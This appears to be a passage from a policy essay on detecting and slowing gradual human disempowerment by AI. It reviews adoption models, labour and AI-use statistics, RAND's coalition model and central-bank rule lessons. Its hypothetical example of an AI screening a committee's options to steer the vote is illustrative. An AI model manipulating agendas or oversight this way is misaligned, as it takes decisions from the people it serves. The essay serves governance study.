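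A government can also start with a trial at a fraction x of full scale. Suppose the trial is enough to reveal any harm. The government gains 10x in the first period and expects 7 from full adoption in the harmless case, but if the system is harmful it cannot reverse the trial, which has an expected cost of 12x. The total is 7 − 2x. A trial at a tenth of full scale is therefore worth 6.8, close to the 7 the government would expect if it could learn about the harm without a trial.

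This depends on the small trial revealing what full adoption would do. If the chance of detecting the harm is only x, the best first step in the same example is to adopt at about 92% of full scale, which gives a value of 5.08. The gain from caution almost disappears, because a trial big enough to be informative commits the government to nearly everything it was trying to avoid.

### Acemoglu and Lensman's case for slow adoption

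Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume independent learning. In their model, each of many sectors can use an old technology or a new one whose productivity grows faster. If the new technology leads to a disaster, every sector still using it suffers damage in proportion to the technology's productivity, and some sectors cannot switch back.

Let µ be the probability that a disaster is coming, given that none has happened yet, and λ the rate at which it would arrive. Each year without a disaster is mildly good news, so µ falls:

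dµ/dt = −λµ(1 − µ)

A planner who wants the most output net of damage should adopt the new technology in a sector as soon as

αN − O > µλη [O/(ρ − o) + (δ − α)N/(ρ − n)].

N and O are the productivities of the new and old technologies, which grow at rates n and o. α is the sector's suitability for the new technology, δN is its yearly damage after a disaster, and ρ is the discount rate. The left side is the gain from adopting this year. On the right, η is the probability that the sector cannot switch back, so µλη is the yearly chance that a disaster strikes and the sector is stuck with the new technology. The bracket is the value of everything the sector would then lose.

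Acemoglu and Lensman's illustration starts with a 20% probability of disaster and an average wait of 20 years if one is coming. A disaster would trap half of the sectors using the technology and cause damage of one to five times their output. If the new technology's productivity grows at 2.6% a year, against 2% for the old one, full adoption takes about 40 years. Solving the inequality with their values shows the safest sectors starting after about 18 years and the riskiest after about 43. By year 20 the probability of disaster has fallen to about 8%, which allows adoption to speed up.

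If the new technology grows at 3.8% a year, the first sectors start adopting it sooner, after about nine years, but full adoption takes longer, almost 60 years. Faster growth increases the damage from a disaster, since the damage grows with the technology. It also reduces the loss from waiting a few years, because more of the benefit lies in the distant future. Faster growth is a reason to adopt more slowly only in sectors where the damage would exceed the output, and a reason to adopt more where the damage would be smaller.

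Firms adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage. In one of the paper's examples, the private damage is the square root of the social damage, so a sector whose social damage is four times its output bears only twice its output. With growth of 2.6%, firms would then complete adoption after about 31 years instead of 43. A tax on use can correct this if it equals the expected damage that firms ignore. With the same values, the tax would start at about 99% of output in the riskiest sector and still be about 42% after 20 years.

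A single tax rate for all sectors can delay adoption but cannot change the order in which sectors adopt. If the sectors most dangerous to society are the safest for the firms in them, those sectors will still adopt the technology first. Acemoglu and Lensman also consider banning the new technology in the most dangerous sectors until a set date, while firms in other sectors choose freely. They show that some such ban always improves on leaving firms alone, if regulators have some idea which sectors are dangerous.

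### Gans's case for learning through use

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans 2024) presents a two-period model in which society learns whether AI is harmful by adopting it. Society chooses a level of adoption x between 0 and 1, which yields a benefit b per unit. AI is harmful with probability µ, in which case it also causes damage d per unit, where d is greater than b. If AI is harmful, the chance that this is discovered in the first period equals x. If no harm appears in that period, the probability that AI is harmful falls to µ(1 − x)/(1 − µx). With no adoption, it stays at µ however long society waits.

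With b = 10, d = 50 and no discounting, a society that cannot learn about the harm should adopt AI only if the probability of harm is below 20%. If adoption is reversible and use reveals the harm, full adoption is worthwhile up to a probability of 33%. At 30%, society expects to lose 5 in the first period but gain 7 in the second, because it will stop if harm appears. In Gans's model, unlike in the earlier example, harm can occur in the first period.

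If adoption is irreversible, learning makes optimists more careful and mild pessimists bolder. At a 15% probability of harm, society should adopt at about 71% of full scale at first, where without learning it would have adopted fully. At 22% it should adopt at about 44%, where it would otherwise have adopted nothing. Above roughly 23% it should not start at all. (These figures come from maximising the payoff that Gans defines, because some of the formulas that the January 2024 draft derives from it contain algebraic slips.)

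Gans compares each kind of learning with a world in which nobody learns anything:

| Source of the news | Reversible adoption | Irreversible, AI looks good on balance | Irreversible, AI looks bad on balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Faster | Slower | Faster or no change |
| Laboratory or time | No change | Slower | No change |

He therefore agrees with Acemoglu and Lensman that an optimistic society should start more slowly if it cannot go back. They disagree about how people learn of harms and how often adoption can be reversed. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of his work, claims that there is "no reason to delay" when harms show only in real use. That is too strong, because in his model a slower start is still better when society is optimistic and cannot go back.

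Acemoglu and Lensman defend their assumption by arguing that people can recognise many misuses of a technology before it is widespread. They concede that early adoption might speed up learning, or add to the risk. Gans replies that laboratory tests can detect the direct effects of AI but not the changes in behaviour that follow. For instance, a test might show that generative AI makes students harder to assess, but not whether they learn more or less over the years as they and their schools adapt.

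For gradual disempowerment, Gans is probably closer to the truth about where information on harm comes from. No laboratory experiment can show whether a state becomes less responsive once it no longer needs its citizens' taxes. *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans 2024) recommends small-scale experiments while the damage can still be limited, which would work for some of the losses. A tax office could replace caseworkers in one region and measure how quickly the remaining staff lose the ability to check the system. But a state that automates one region still depends on taxpayers everywhere else, so the trial would reveal little about the political effects. Those may appear only when automation is so widespread that it is hard to reverse.

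In both models, the absence of bad news is also reassuring. In Acemoglu and Lensman's, a disaster is a sudden event that everyone recognises when it happens. A slow loss of influence may have no such moment. In the bistable model of Park and colleagues, human skill rises for a while even as society moves towards dependence. Twenty years without bad news lower the probability of disaster from 20% to 8% only if the available indicators would have shown a disaster in those years. Otherwise, the probability should stay at 20%, and the planned acceleration would have no basis.

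### Slowing automation without a catastrophe

A government may have reason to slow automation even if it is sure no disaster will follow. In *Optimal Gradualism*, Lehr and Restrepo (2024) consider workers whose jobs a new technology can do more cheaply. Everyone eventually earns more than before, but displaced workers take years to move to other work, and their wages fall in the meantime.

A temporary tax on the technology supports those wages. A small tax costs society very little, because it prevents only uses of the technology that are barely cheaper than a worker. Yet it raises pay for everyone still in the affected jobs when they most need the money. As the tax rises, it blocks more valuable uses and the cost grows faster than the gain, so the best tax is moderate. It should fall over time, because fewer people remain in the affected jobs to benefit from it.

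Lehr and Restrepo fit the model to the automation of routine jobs in the United States, such as clerical and production work. Only about 2.7% of affected workers a year moved to other kinds of work. When retirement and new entrants are included, the number of households in these jobs takes about 15 years to halve in the model. The best tax on automation technology is 7.5% to 10% between 1985 and 1995, then declines, reaching 1% by 2020 in the scenario with the fastest phase-out. With the tax, the affected workers' welfare rises by up to 1% instead of falling by 1% to 3%.

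The same method, applied to trade, gives a best tax on Chinese imports of 5% to 10% from 1991 to 2000. Colombia cut its effective tariffs by 37.5% within two years from 1990, whereas under the model's best policy they would still have been at a quarter of their initial level after ten years. Such a fast cut would have made sense only if about 20% of workers in the protected industries could move each year, and the estimate is about 3%.

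Beraja and Zorzi (2024), in *Inefficient Automation*, arrive at a similar tax for a different reason. Displaced workers expect their incomes to recover but can't borrow enough in the meantime. Firms deciding whether to automate compare present and future profits at the market interest rate, ignoring that automation lowers workers' incomes when they value an extra dollar most. Firms therefore automate too much too early, even by the standards of a government that does not want to redistribute income.

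The best automation tax in Beraja and Zorzi's model starts at about 5%, rises to 7% over a decade and is close to zero by year 25. It lengthens the time it takes for half of the automation to happen from 16 years to 22. Welfare rises by 0.80% for workers in automated jobs, but falls by 0.19% for other workers and 0.08% for new generations. The overall gain is 0.20%. The abstract of their 2022 working paper put the overall gain at 4%, so the size of the benefit is much less certain than its direction. The government would need to pay the average displaced worker about $20,000 in wage top-ups to help them as much as the tax does.

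Other economists find that a smaller tax on robots is best when the only aim is to reduce lasting inequality. IndustryWeek's *Should We Tax Robots?* reports that Costinot and Werning put it at 1% to 3.7% of a robot's value.

Lehr and Restrepo's results support a brake on AI integration over a brake on AI development. They find no gain from slower technical progress in either American case, even without a tax. With the best tax in place, faster progress always raises welfare in their model. A tax on AI use raises money that the government can share out, and it leaves the better technology available for later. Slower progress also protects wages, but society loses the technology's benefits and the government collects no revenue.

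However, taxes of this size would do little to slow a technology whose cost falls quickly. In Lehr and Restrepo's estimates, automation reduced the cost of routine work by about 30% over 21 years. At that average pace, a 10% tax would delay by nearly seven years the point at which a machine becomes cheaper than a worker. If the cost of using AI for a task halved every year, the delay would be about seven weeks. To cause the same delay, a tax would have to be higher the faster the technology's cost fell.

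In both models, the phase-out also depends on displaced workers gradually moving into jobs that automation does not affect. If AI could do those jobs too, the reason for ending the tax would disappear. Both models measure well-being only by people's consumption and, in some versions, the effort of working. In the models, a household that loses a job but receives the same income from the state is therefore no worse off, although its influence over employers and the state may have declined.

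### Rival states and a government losing its power

All four models have a single government that considers only its own economy. Suppose instead that two rival countries each face the irreversible choice from the first example, and that news arrives whether or not anyone adopts. If both wait, each gets 7. If only one adopts, the other falls behind. If falling behind lowers a country's payoff by more than 2, a country that expects its rival to adopt will adopt too, and both end up with 5.

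Trust would be enough to solve this if each country preferred to wait whenever the other waited. But if adopting alone also brings an advantage worth more than 2, each will adopt even when it is certain the other would wait. Only an agreement that the two can verify and enforce would then keep them both at 7. Learning through use is a further complication, because a cautious rival might learn from the first country's experience without adopting, provided that the first country publishes what it finds.

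The models also assume that the government can act on what it learns. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, some sectors cannot stop using the new technology after a disaster, but the planner can still keep it out of all the others. A government that is losing influence may not be able to do even that. Suppose that in the second period of the example the government can refuse adoption only with probability s, and that otherwise firms adopt regardless of the news. Waiting is then worth 7 if the government keeps its power and −5 if it doesn't, or 12s − 5 on average. If s is below five sixths, waiting is worth less than adopting immediately.

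Reversible adoption depends on the same power. It is worth 17 if the government is certain to be able to withdraw the system, and 5 + 12s if the probability of being able to is s. *Radical Optionality* argues for building the capacity to govern AI now, whether one is optimistic or pessimistic about the technology, because meaningful governance may later become impossible. The example supports that argument, since raising the probability of retaining this power by ten percentage points adds 1.2 whether the government adopts early or waits.

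In practice, s would also depend on how far AI integration has gone. Using AI widely enough to reveal the harm could weaken the institutions that would have to respond to it. Gans treats adoption as either reversible or irreversible from the start, so his model cannot represent this drawback of learning through use.

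## What current data show about human influence, and how late they show it

A government setting a trigger today would have to use figures collected for other purposes. Five candidates concern work and production. The last column of the table is a judgement, because there are no past cases to test it against.

| Indicator | Latest value | Publication delay | Later changes | Likely timing against a loss of influence |
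|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour's share of US business output | 53.0% (July to September 2026) | About five weeks | Revisions of up to 0.4 points in 2026 | Lags workers' loss of bargaining power, may lead political losses |
| AI's share of output | Nobody measures it | None yet | None yet | Probably coincident |
| US firms using AI | 22% (reported August 2026) | Weeks, or three months for details | New wording in November 2025 broke the series | Leads, but also rises when AI does no harm |
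| Jobs of 22–25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI | 19% below the level they would have reached by keeping pace with other occupations (June 2026) | About six weeks | Headline measure changed in 2026 | May lead wider job losses |
| AI's share of work at Anthropic | Over 80% of merged code (May 2026), leads 26% of AI research and development (August 2026) | Weeks, at the company's discretion | No outside audit | May lead other workplaces |

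### Labour's share and AI's share

Labour's share of income has the longest record. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes it every quarter for the nonfarm business sector, which produces about three quarters of GDP. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that the latest value, 53.0%, is the lowest since the series began in 1947. This figure is not comparable with the 60% of GDP that Kulveit and colleagues cite, because it excludes government.

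The revisions are large compared with the changes that a trigger would have to catch. Hiring Lab (2026) reported a share of 54.1% for the first quarter of 2026, and a month later Quartz (2026) gave 53.7% for the same quarter. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) put the second quarter at 52.9% in August, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) lowered this to 52.8% in September. If 53.0% was a record low in November, the bureau must have raised its second-quarter figure after September. In that case, a brake set to apply below 53% would have taken effect in August because of a figure that was later revised upward.

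The fall in the second quarter also had little to do with machines replacing workers. Labour's share equals the labour cost of a unit of output divided by the price of that unit. That quarter, unit labour costs rose at an annual rate of 1.3% and prices at 7.0%, enough to explain the drop from 53.7% to 52.9%. If prices had risen by 2.4% a year, as they did across the business sector in 2025, the share would have been about 53.6%. Daily Sabah's *US workers' share of GDP slides to fresh record low* (2026) attributes the longer-run decline mainly to weaker unions and the move of factory jobs abroad. A trigger based on this measure would need to separate AI's effect from these other causes.

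Firms often keep staff for a while after they stop needing them, so labour's share of income would probably fall only after workers had lost bargaining power. The fall might still give some warning of political losses, since a state stops depending on workers' taxes only once their incomes have shrunk. But the warning depends on a working statistical office. The Productivity Institute (2026) notes that a 43-day government shutdown delayed the figures for the third quarter of 2025 by two months.

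AI's share of output would be a more direct measure, but nobody has measured it. National accounts divide income between labour and capital, and income from AI is scattered among profits, software spending and cloud services. The share can also be defined in more than one way. Suppose a law firm bills $10 million a year and spends $5 million of it on routine legal work, which it then hands to an AI service for $1 million. AI now accounts for a tenth of the firm's output by cost, but half by the work it took over. If the price of the service halves, AI's share by cost falls to a twentieth, although the firm depends on AI as much as before.

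### Firms' use of AI

The US Census Bureau publishes results every two weeks from a representative survey that asks firms whether they use AI. *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (U.S. Census Bureau, 2026) reports that between 17% and 20% did so from December 2025 to May 2026. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) put the figure at 22% in August. More detailed results take longer. The *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (U.S. Census Bureau, 2026) came out on 7 May with results from extra questions on AI that firms had answered by 8 February.

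Until November 2025 the survey asked about AI used in "producing goods or services", and in mid-2025 about 9% of firms said they used it. The bureau then began asking about AI in "any of its business functions", and by December the figure was at least 17% (Federal Reserve, 2026). Some of the increase was real, as Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, calculates that adoption grew by 68% in the year to September 2025 under the old wording. At that rate the old question would have given about 12% in December, so a 15% threshold would have been crossed only because the wording changed.

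Measured AI adoption also depends on whom the surveyors ask. In the winter of 2025–26, 18% of US firms used AI, but *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) finds that they employed 32% of workers. Allen reports that about 41% of individuals used generative AI for work. @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026) describes a survey of about 6,000 executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia, in which 69% of firms used some kind of AI. A law that set a limit on "AI adoption" would have to specify the survey question and the population as exactly as the limit itself.

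The survey's question about firms' plans is useful for early warning. At the start of 2025, about 9% of firms expected to use AI within six months, and by the end of June about 9% did. The following winter, 22% expected to use it within six months, close to the share the Minneapolis Fed reported as using it in August. Planned use therefore seems to lead actual use by about half a year, though only two forecasts support this.

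### Young workers in exposed jobs

Payroll records provide the most closely watched sign of AI's effect on jobs. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) tracks between 3.5 and 5 million US employees a month at firms that use the payroll company ADP. It ranks occupations by how far language models could take over or speed up their tasks. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22–25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. Their employment in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). Older workers show no comparable gap.

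Remote work is one rival explanation for the slower growth in young workers' employment in jobs exposed to AI. People can often do these jobs from home, and firms may hire fewer beginners if training them remotely is hard. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that, before any adjustment, employment of young workers grew 17.9 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed. Adjusting for how much people in each occupation work from home leaves a gap of 15.2 points, so remote work explains little of it.

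Education is a more serious alternative explanation. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation cuts the gap to 9.1 points. Adjusting for education, remote work and interest rates together cuts it to 8.0, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. AI could still be a cause, because it may be replacing the kind of knowledge that people acquire at university. The timing is also uncertain. A review by SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, mentions similar effects on hiring in the US and the UK from 2022, but ChatGPT only appeared in the last weeks of that year. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found differences between exposed and other occupations during the pandemic, and they present their results as descriptive.

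The gap could be a leading indicator because it comes from hiring, and firms can stop recruiting long before they dismiss anyone. In these data, fewer young workers have been leaving or losing their jobs since 2022. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* proposes such groups as a leading indicator for wider employment, but nobody has yet seen whether a gap like this one spreads to older workers. The overall unemployment rate, often proposed as a trigger, would barely move, because total employment in the sample has risen by about 6% since 2022 and 22–25-year-olds make up less than a tenth of that total. If the gap lasts, fewer experienced people will be able to check AI or take work back from it in ten years, which would lengthen the effect lag of any later brake.

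The data reach the public quickly. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, released the June figures on 12 August. The employment gap for young workers took far longer to recognize. They first documented it in August 2025, 33 months after ChatGPT came out. Their successive headline figures of 13%, 16% and 19% are not directly comparable, because the first two were calculated differently. On the current measure, the gap grew from 15% to 19% between July 2025 and June 2026.

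### AI's share of work at the laboratories

AI companies have gone furthest in handing over their own work to AI. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic (2026) reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its software in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In September, Anthropic added that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

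Anthropic chooses what to count and when to publish, and it used its own models to rate how much of the research Claude leads. The company has a commercial reason to report impressive numbers, and might have a reason to report lower ones if a brake depended on them. Still, these are the only figures here that measure how much of an organisation's core work AI does. If other workplaces come to use AI as the laboratories do, the figures are a leading indicator for the rest of the economy.

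### Ratings of democracy

Political influence is harder to measure. V-Dem, a research project at the University of Gothenburg, asks thousands of experts to rate features of democracy in the countries they know. Each spring it publishes scores for the previous year and recalculates those for earlier years. For more than a decade, these scores have shown democracy declining around the world.

Little and Meng (2024), in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, checked this decline against facts that need little judgement, such as how often incumbents lose elections and whether leaders evade term limits. They found little sign of a global decline. Either leaders now weaken democracy in subtler ways that don't show up in such facts, or the experts have become more pessimistic. Little and Meng consider pessimism the simpler explanation, though they don't rule out the other.

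Knutsen and other V-Dem researchers replied in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* (2024) that the countable facts cover too little of what makes a country democratic. A government can hold elections on schedule while it intimidates judges and buys up newspapers. They also found little evidence that their experts had become more pessimistic.

V-Dem's view implies that expert ratings fall before objective measures do, while Little and Meng's implies that the ratings have wrongly shown a decline for years. Election results would take a long time to settle the disagreement. If the world holds 50 national elections a year and incumbents' rate of defeat drops from 30% to 25%, researchers would need about 610 elections from before the drop and as many from after it, or roughly 12 years of each, to establish the drop with 95% confidence.

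Gradual disempowerment would probably be subtler than any backsliding so far. Governments could keep losing elections and leaving office on time while their successors could change less and less. Only expert judgement would detect that, so it matters whether the experts' standards drift. V-Dem already asks experts to rate short descriptions of invented countries, which helps it compare strict raters with lenient ones. If experts rated the same descriptions every year, a fall in the scores would show that the experts had become more pessimistic.

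### Conversations with an AI system

*Who's in Charge?*, the January 2026 study of situational disempowerment, looks at individuals. It used an automated, privacy-preserving method to check about 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 for three ways an exchange could weaken someone's control over their own life. The exchange could distort their beliefs about reality, replace their value judgements with the AI's, or lead them to act against their own values, for example by sending their partner a message written entirely by the AI.

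About one conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort a person's beliefs, one in 2,100 to distort their value judgements, and one in 6,000 to distort their actions. Mild potential was much more common, at between one in 50 and one in 70 conversations. The rates were higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. These figures count conversations that could disempower someone, and the researchers usually could not see what people did afterwards.

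In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe potential for disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not tell whether the increase came from changes in the model, its users or the users' willingness to leave ratings. Users also rated the potentially disempowering exchanges more favourably than others. A survey asking people whether AI had made them feel less in control might therefore miss the problem while they found the help pleasant.

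This kind of monitoring is fast, since only about two months passed between the conversations and the paper. But it covers only one company's product and does not measure collective influence.

### RAND's model of who can decide

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) of RAND, a US policy research organisation, propose a way to measure collective influence directly. They start from social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn individual preferences into decisions. Their central concept is the decisive coalition, a group that gets its way whenever its members agree, whatever everyone else wants. Such a coalition is minimal if it would lose that power by losing any one member.

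They track the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and the mix of humans and AI systems in them. In a committee of five people deciding by simple majority, any three members form a minimal decisive coalition, so there are ten such groups. In the model's end state, a single minimal coalition decides everything.

In the model, people can lose influence in three ways. The simplest is disenfranchisement, in which fewer people take part. If two members of the committee leave and nobody replaces them, any two of the remaining three can decide, and only three minimal coalitions are left.

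In AI enfranchisement, AI systems gain decision-making power themselves. If they take over two of the five seats, there are still ten minimal coalitions of three members, but nine now include an AI system. If both AI seats run on the same model and always vote alike, they need only one human ally to win. The humans can outvote them only if all three agree. Membership counts would still show people holding 60% of the votes.

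The third mechanism, agenda control, does not even change the committee's membership. Suppose all five members are human and must choose a use for an empty building. All rank a clinic first, then a library, then offices, then a car park. An AI system screens the proposals and passes on only the offices and the car park. The committee then votes unanimously for offices, its members' third choice, even though people cast every vote, any three of them could still have carried the motion, and nobody overruled anyone.

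Whoever programs or runs the screening could have led the group to choose the library by shortlisting it with the offices. The coalition metrics can reveal this, but only if someone calculates them over all four proposals. Even five people who agree can no longer determine the choice between the clinic and the offices. An organization that kept only the final shortlists could not detect this influence, so it would also have to keep the rejected options and have people review a sample of them.

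Moon and Boudreaux also recommend that organisations test whether they could restore human decision-making. Such a test would bear more directly on irreversibility than any figure in the table, because it would show whether the means of reversal still exist. Their end state, in which a single coalition decides everything, is a less useful marker. That coalition could consist entirely of people, as in a dictatorship, and people might lose the means of recovery long before power became that concentrated. The metrics also suit bodies with formal voting rules better than markets or cultural life. Moon and Boudreaux propose minimum levels of human participation for areas such as democratic governance and critical infrastructure, so the next step would be to calculate their metrics for a few real institutions.

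### When use of AI is not a loss of influence

The online post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that people who use AI to write all their code are not necessarily disempowered, and that many would see this as the AI doing valuable work for them. Rising adoption figures could therefore mean that people achieve more of what they want or that they have stopped deciding what they want.

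According to MH&L's *Half of Small Business Workers Use AI*, 64% of small-business workers who use AI do so mainly for tasks such as drafting and summarising, and only 6% use it to automate work with minimal human involvement. A trigger based on the number of users would count both groups equally. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that among 22–25-year-olds, employment fell in occupations where people mostly use Claude to do tasks for them, but stayed flat or rose where they mostly use it as an aid. Employment data can therefore help distinguish AI that replaces workers from AI that assists them, but they don't show whether people who keep their jobs simply approve whatever the AI suggests.

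In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how wide a range of decisions the AI handles. Override rates are easy to collect because many systems already log them, and they could change well before anyone loses a job or an election. But a falling rate could mean either that the AI's recommendations have improved or that people have stopped checking them.

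Suppose an AI system recommends decisions on benefit claims and gets 10% of them wrong. Caseworkers catch four fifths of the errors, so they override 8% of its recommendations. A year later they override only 1.6%. The system may have improved and now get only 2% wrong, with caseworkers still catching four fifths of the errors. Or it may still get 10% wrong, with caseworkers now catching only 16% of the errors.

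To tell these cases apart, the post suggests planting errors that overseers ought to reject and checking whether they do. In the example, caseworkers would catch 80% of planted errors if the system had improved and 16% if they had started to rubber-stamp. Distinguishing a catch rate of 80% from one of 70% with 95% confidence takes about 140 planted errors in each period. A large office could fit that many into a few months, so it would detect even this modest decline long before a national statistic moved.

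A commenter on the post notes that planted errors tend to be the kind testers expect, and that the test ignores reasons, such as fear of liability, why an institution might not act on an error its staff have noticed. Testers could partly fix the second problem by following a planted error until someone corrects the decision. Overseers might also learn to recognise the tests, which is a form of gaming.

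The post also recommends interviewing people who use AI in a given sector. Interviews could reveal that caseworkers see errors but are afraid to report them, or that they no longer understand the system well enough to object. Because interviews are slow and hard to compare from year to year, they are better for checking once a year what the faster measures mean than for triggering automatic brakes. Relying only on people's own reports would be risky, since Claude's users gave favourable ratings to exchanges that might disempower them.

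### Does slow diffusion leave enough time?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), two computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that societies will have time to respond. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the spread of those products through the economy. The last step is only as fast as people and organisations change. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to redesign buildings and working practices around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect regulation and the need for reliability to slow adoption further in areas where mistakes are dangerous, such as medicine. They also expect people to keep control by moving into jobs supervising AI.

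If they are right about the speed, it matters a great deal for the timing condition. Erosion at half the pace doubles the available time, while publishing data or passing a law would still take about as long. But ministers may pay less attention to slow erosion, which would use up part of the extra time.

AI capability has advanced quickly since Narayanan and Kapoor wrote. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, rates a model by the length of the tasks it can complete half of the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. In January it put GPT-5, released in August 2025, at about three and a half hours. By the following March it estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, the limit of what its tasks can reliably measure. The share of US firms using AI rose only from 18% to 22% over eight months of 2025–26, so use grew much more slowly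 than capability, as Narayanan and Kapoor would predict.

AI use is also still shallow in most places. More than 90% of the firms in the survey reported by @IT had seen no effect of AI on employment between 2023 and 2025. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) describes a Goldman Sachs survey of firms that had taken part in the bank's training programme. Even in this atypical group, where 86% used AI, only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations.

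The strongest version of the slow-diffusion case has not held up, though. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* argued from the Census data of late 2025 that business adoption had stalled, but adoption has since risen. If it keeps rising by half a percentage point a month, half of US firms will use AI in 56 months. That is close to the total lag of 57 months in the invented example where parliament has to approve the brake. Half of firms using AI is not a point of no return, but even at this moderate pace, the economy would change a great deal between the alarm going off and the brake taking effect.

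Averages also hide the organisations that move fastest. At Anthropic, AI's share of merged code went from low single digits to over 80% in about 15 months. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly call this an exception, because software companies face few of the obstacles that slow a hospital, and an AI company knows its own product unusually well. The exception matters because the people at these companies decide how the next AI systems will work. It also shows how quickly an organisation can hand over its work once it wants to. If a tax authority moved at that speed from the start of 2025, the yearly index from the earlier example would first show the change in September 2026, several months after AI had taken over most of the work.

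## The record of interest-rate rules and central-bank thresholds

Central banks have used published statistics to set policy for decades, and economists have compared the figures officials had at the time with the revised figures published years later. That record covers two designs that a brake on AI could copy: a formula that adjusts the response slightly whenever the data change, and a published number at which officials may change course.

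### A response in proportion

Taylor (1993), in *Discretion versus policy rules in practice*, proposed a formula for the federal funds rate, the overnight interest rate that the US Federal Reserve steers:

rate = 2 + inflation + 0.5 × (inflation − 2) + 0.5 × output gap

The 2 at the start is the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) that Taylor assumed would neither stimulate nor restrain the economy. Adding inflation converts it into an ordinary interest rate. The third term adds half a point for every point by which the past year's inflation exceeds a 2% target. The output gap is the percentage by which output is above or below its trend. The last term adds half a point for each percent above trend and subtracts half a point for each percent below. With inflation at 2% and output on trend, the rate is 4%.

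Because inflation appears twice in the rule, a one-point rise in inflation raises the interest rate by 1.5 points. If the rate rose by less than inflation, borrowing would become cheaper in real terms while inflation was rising. A tax on AI use could fail in the same way if it rose more slowly than the incentive to replace people.

The formula has no threshold, so small changes in the data produce small changes in the rate. With a threshold, a small change can switch the whole response on or off. Suppose a law taxes AI use at 5% whenever labour's share of output is below 53%. A revision from 52.9% to 53.1% would end the tax. If the tax were instead one percentage point for each point the share is below 55%, the same revision would only lower it from 2.1% to 1.9%. A proportional response can also start early, since a false alarm does little harm while the response is small. But a small response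 may achieve little, and some brakes, such as a ban on AI in certain decisions, are all-or-nothing.

Taylor did not want officials to follow the formula mechanically. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the price of oil rose from $21 a barrel to a peak of $46. The president's Council of Economic Advisers estimated that a temporary 50% rise in the oil price would add about 1% to the general price level, which would raise the formula's interest rate by up to 1.5 points. Taylor thought such an increase would have been a mistake. The current oil price had risen by $25, but the price for delivery in December 1991 had risen by only about $4, so traders expected the shock to pass. The fall in labour's share in the second quarter of 2026 is a similar case, because it happened mainly as a result of a jump in prices. Taylor proposed giving officials the formula's result as one input among several.

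Taylor's formula matched actual US interest rates from 1987 to 1992 closely, except when the Federal Reserve cut rates after the 1987 stock-market crash. Teryoshin (2023), in *Historical Performance of Rule-Like Monetary Policy*, compared nine countries' interest rates with several such rules, using the data available at the time. Economies were more stable when policy stayed closer to a rule, mainly because inflation was steadier. Causation may partly run the other way, since a central bank can follow a simple rule more easily when the economy is calm.

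### The output gap as officials saw it

Inflation is fairly easy to measure, but the output gap is harder because nobody observes the trend. Suppose inflation is 4% and economists estimate the gap at −3%. The formula gives 2 + 4 + 1 − 1.5 = 5.5%. Years later, they revise the gap to +1%, and the formula gives 7.5%. The 5.5% rate was only 1.5% after inflation, below the neutral 2%, so the central bank was stimulating an economy already above its trend when it should have been restraining it.

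Revisions of this size have occurred. Orphanides and van Norden (2002), in *The Unreliability of Output-Gap Estimates in Real Time*, found that revisions of the US output gap were about as large as the gap itself. In their 2001 working paper, they tested eight ways of estimating the trend, using data from 1966 to 1997. For five of them, the first estimate of the gap had the wrong sign more than 40% of the time. The Federal Reserve staff did no better. Their estimates for the 1980s and early 1990s later changed by a typical 2.8 percentage points, enough to shift the interest rate given by Taylor's formula by 1.4 points.

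The errors were also persistent. In the most persistent case, an error would take more than four years to shrink by half, and in the least persistent, about nine months. Averaging several readings removes random noise but does little about an error that recurs in each of them. If a government waited for a second year's figure on human influence before acting, that figure could contain the same error as the first.

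Most of the problem came from estimating a trend at the end of a series, and only a minor part came from revisions to the output data. When output dips, the economy may have fallen below its trend, or the trend itself may have slowed, and only later data can show which. Better statistics on current output would therefore not help much. Adding inflation data should in principle help to locate the trend, but it did not make the estimates more reliable, because it required estimating more quantities from the same short record.

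These errors change how well a rule appears to work. In *Monetary Policy Rules Based on Real-Time Data*, Orphanides (2001) showed that Taylor's formula gives considerably different interest rates with the data available at the time than with revised data. In an earlier version of the paper (Orphanides 1997), the largest gap from 1987 to 1992 was nearly two percentage points. Over those years, using the formula with the Federal Reserve's internal forecasts would have predicted the interest rate less accurately than assuming it would stay the same as in the previous quarter.

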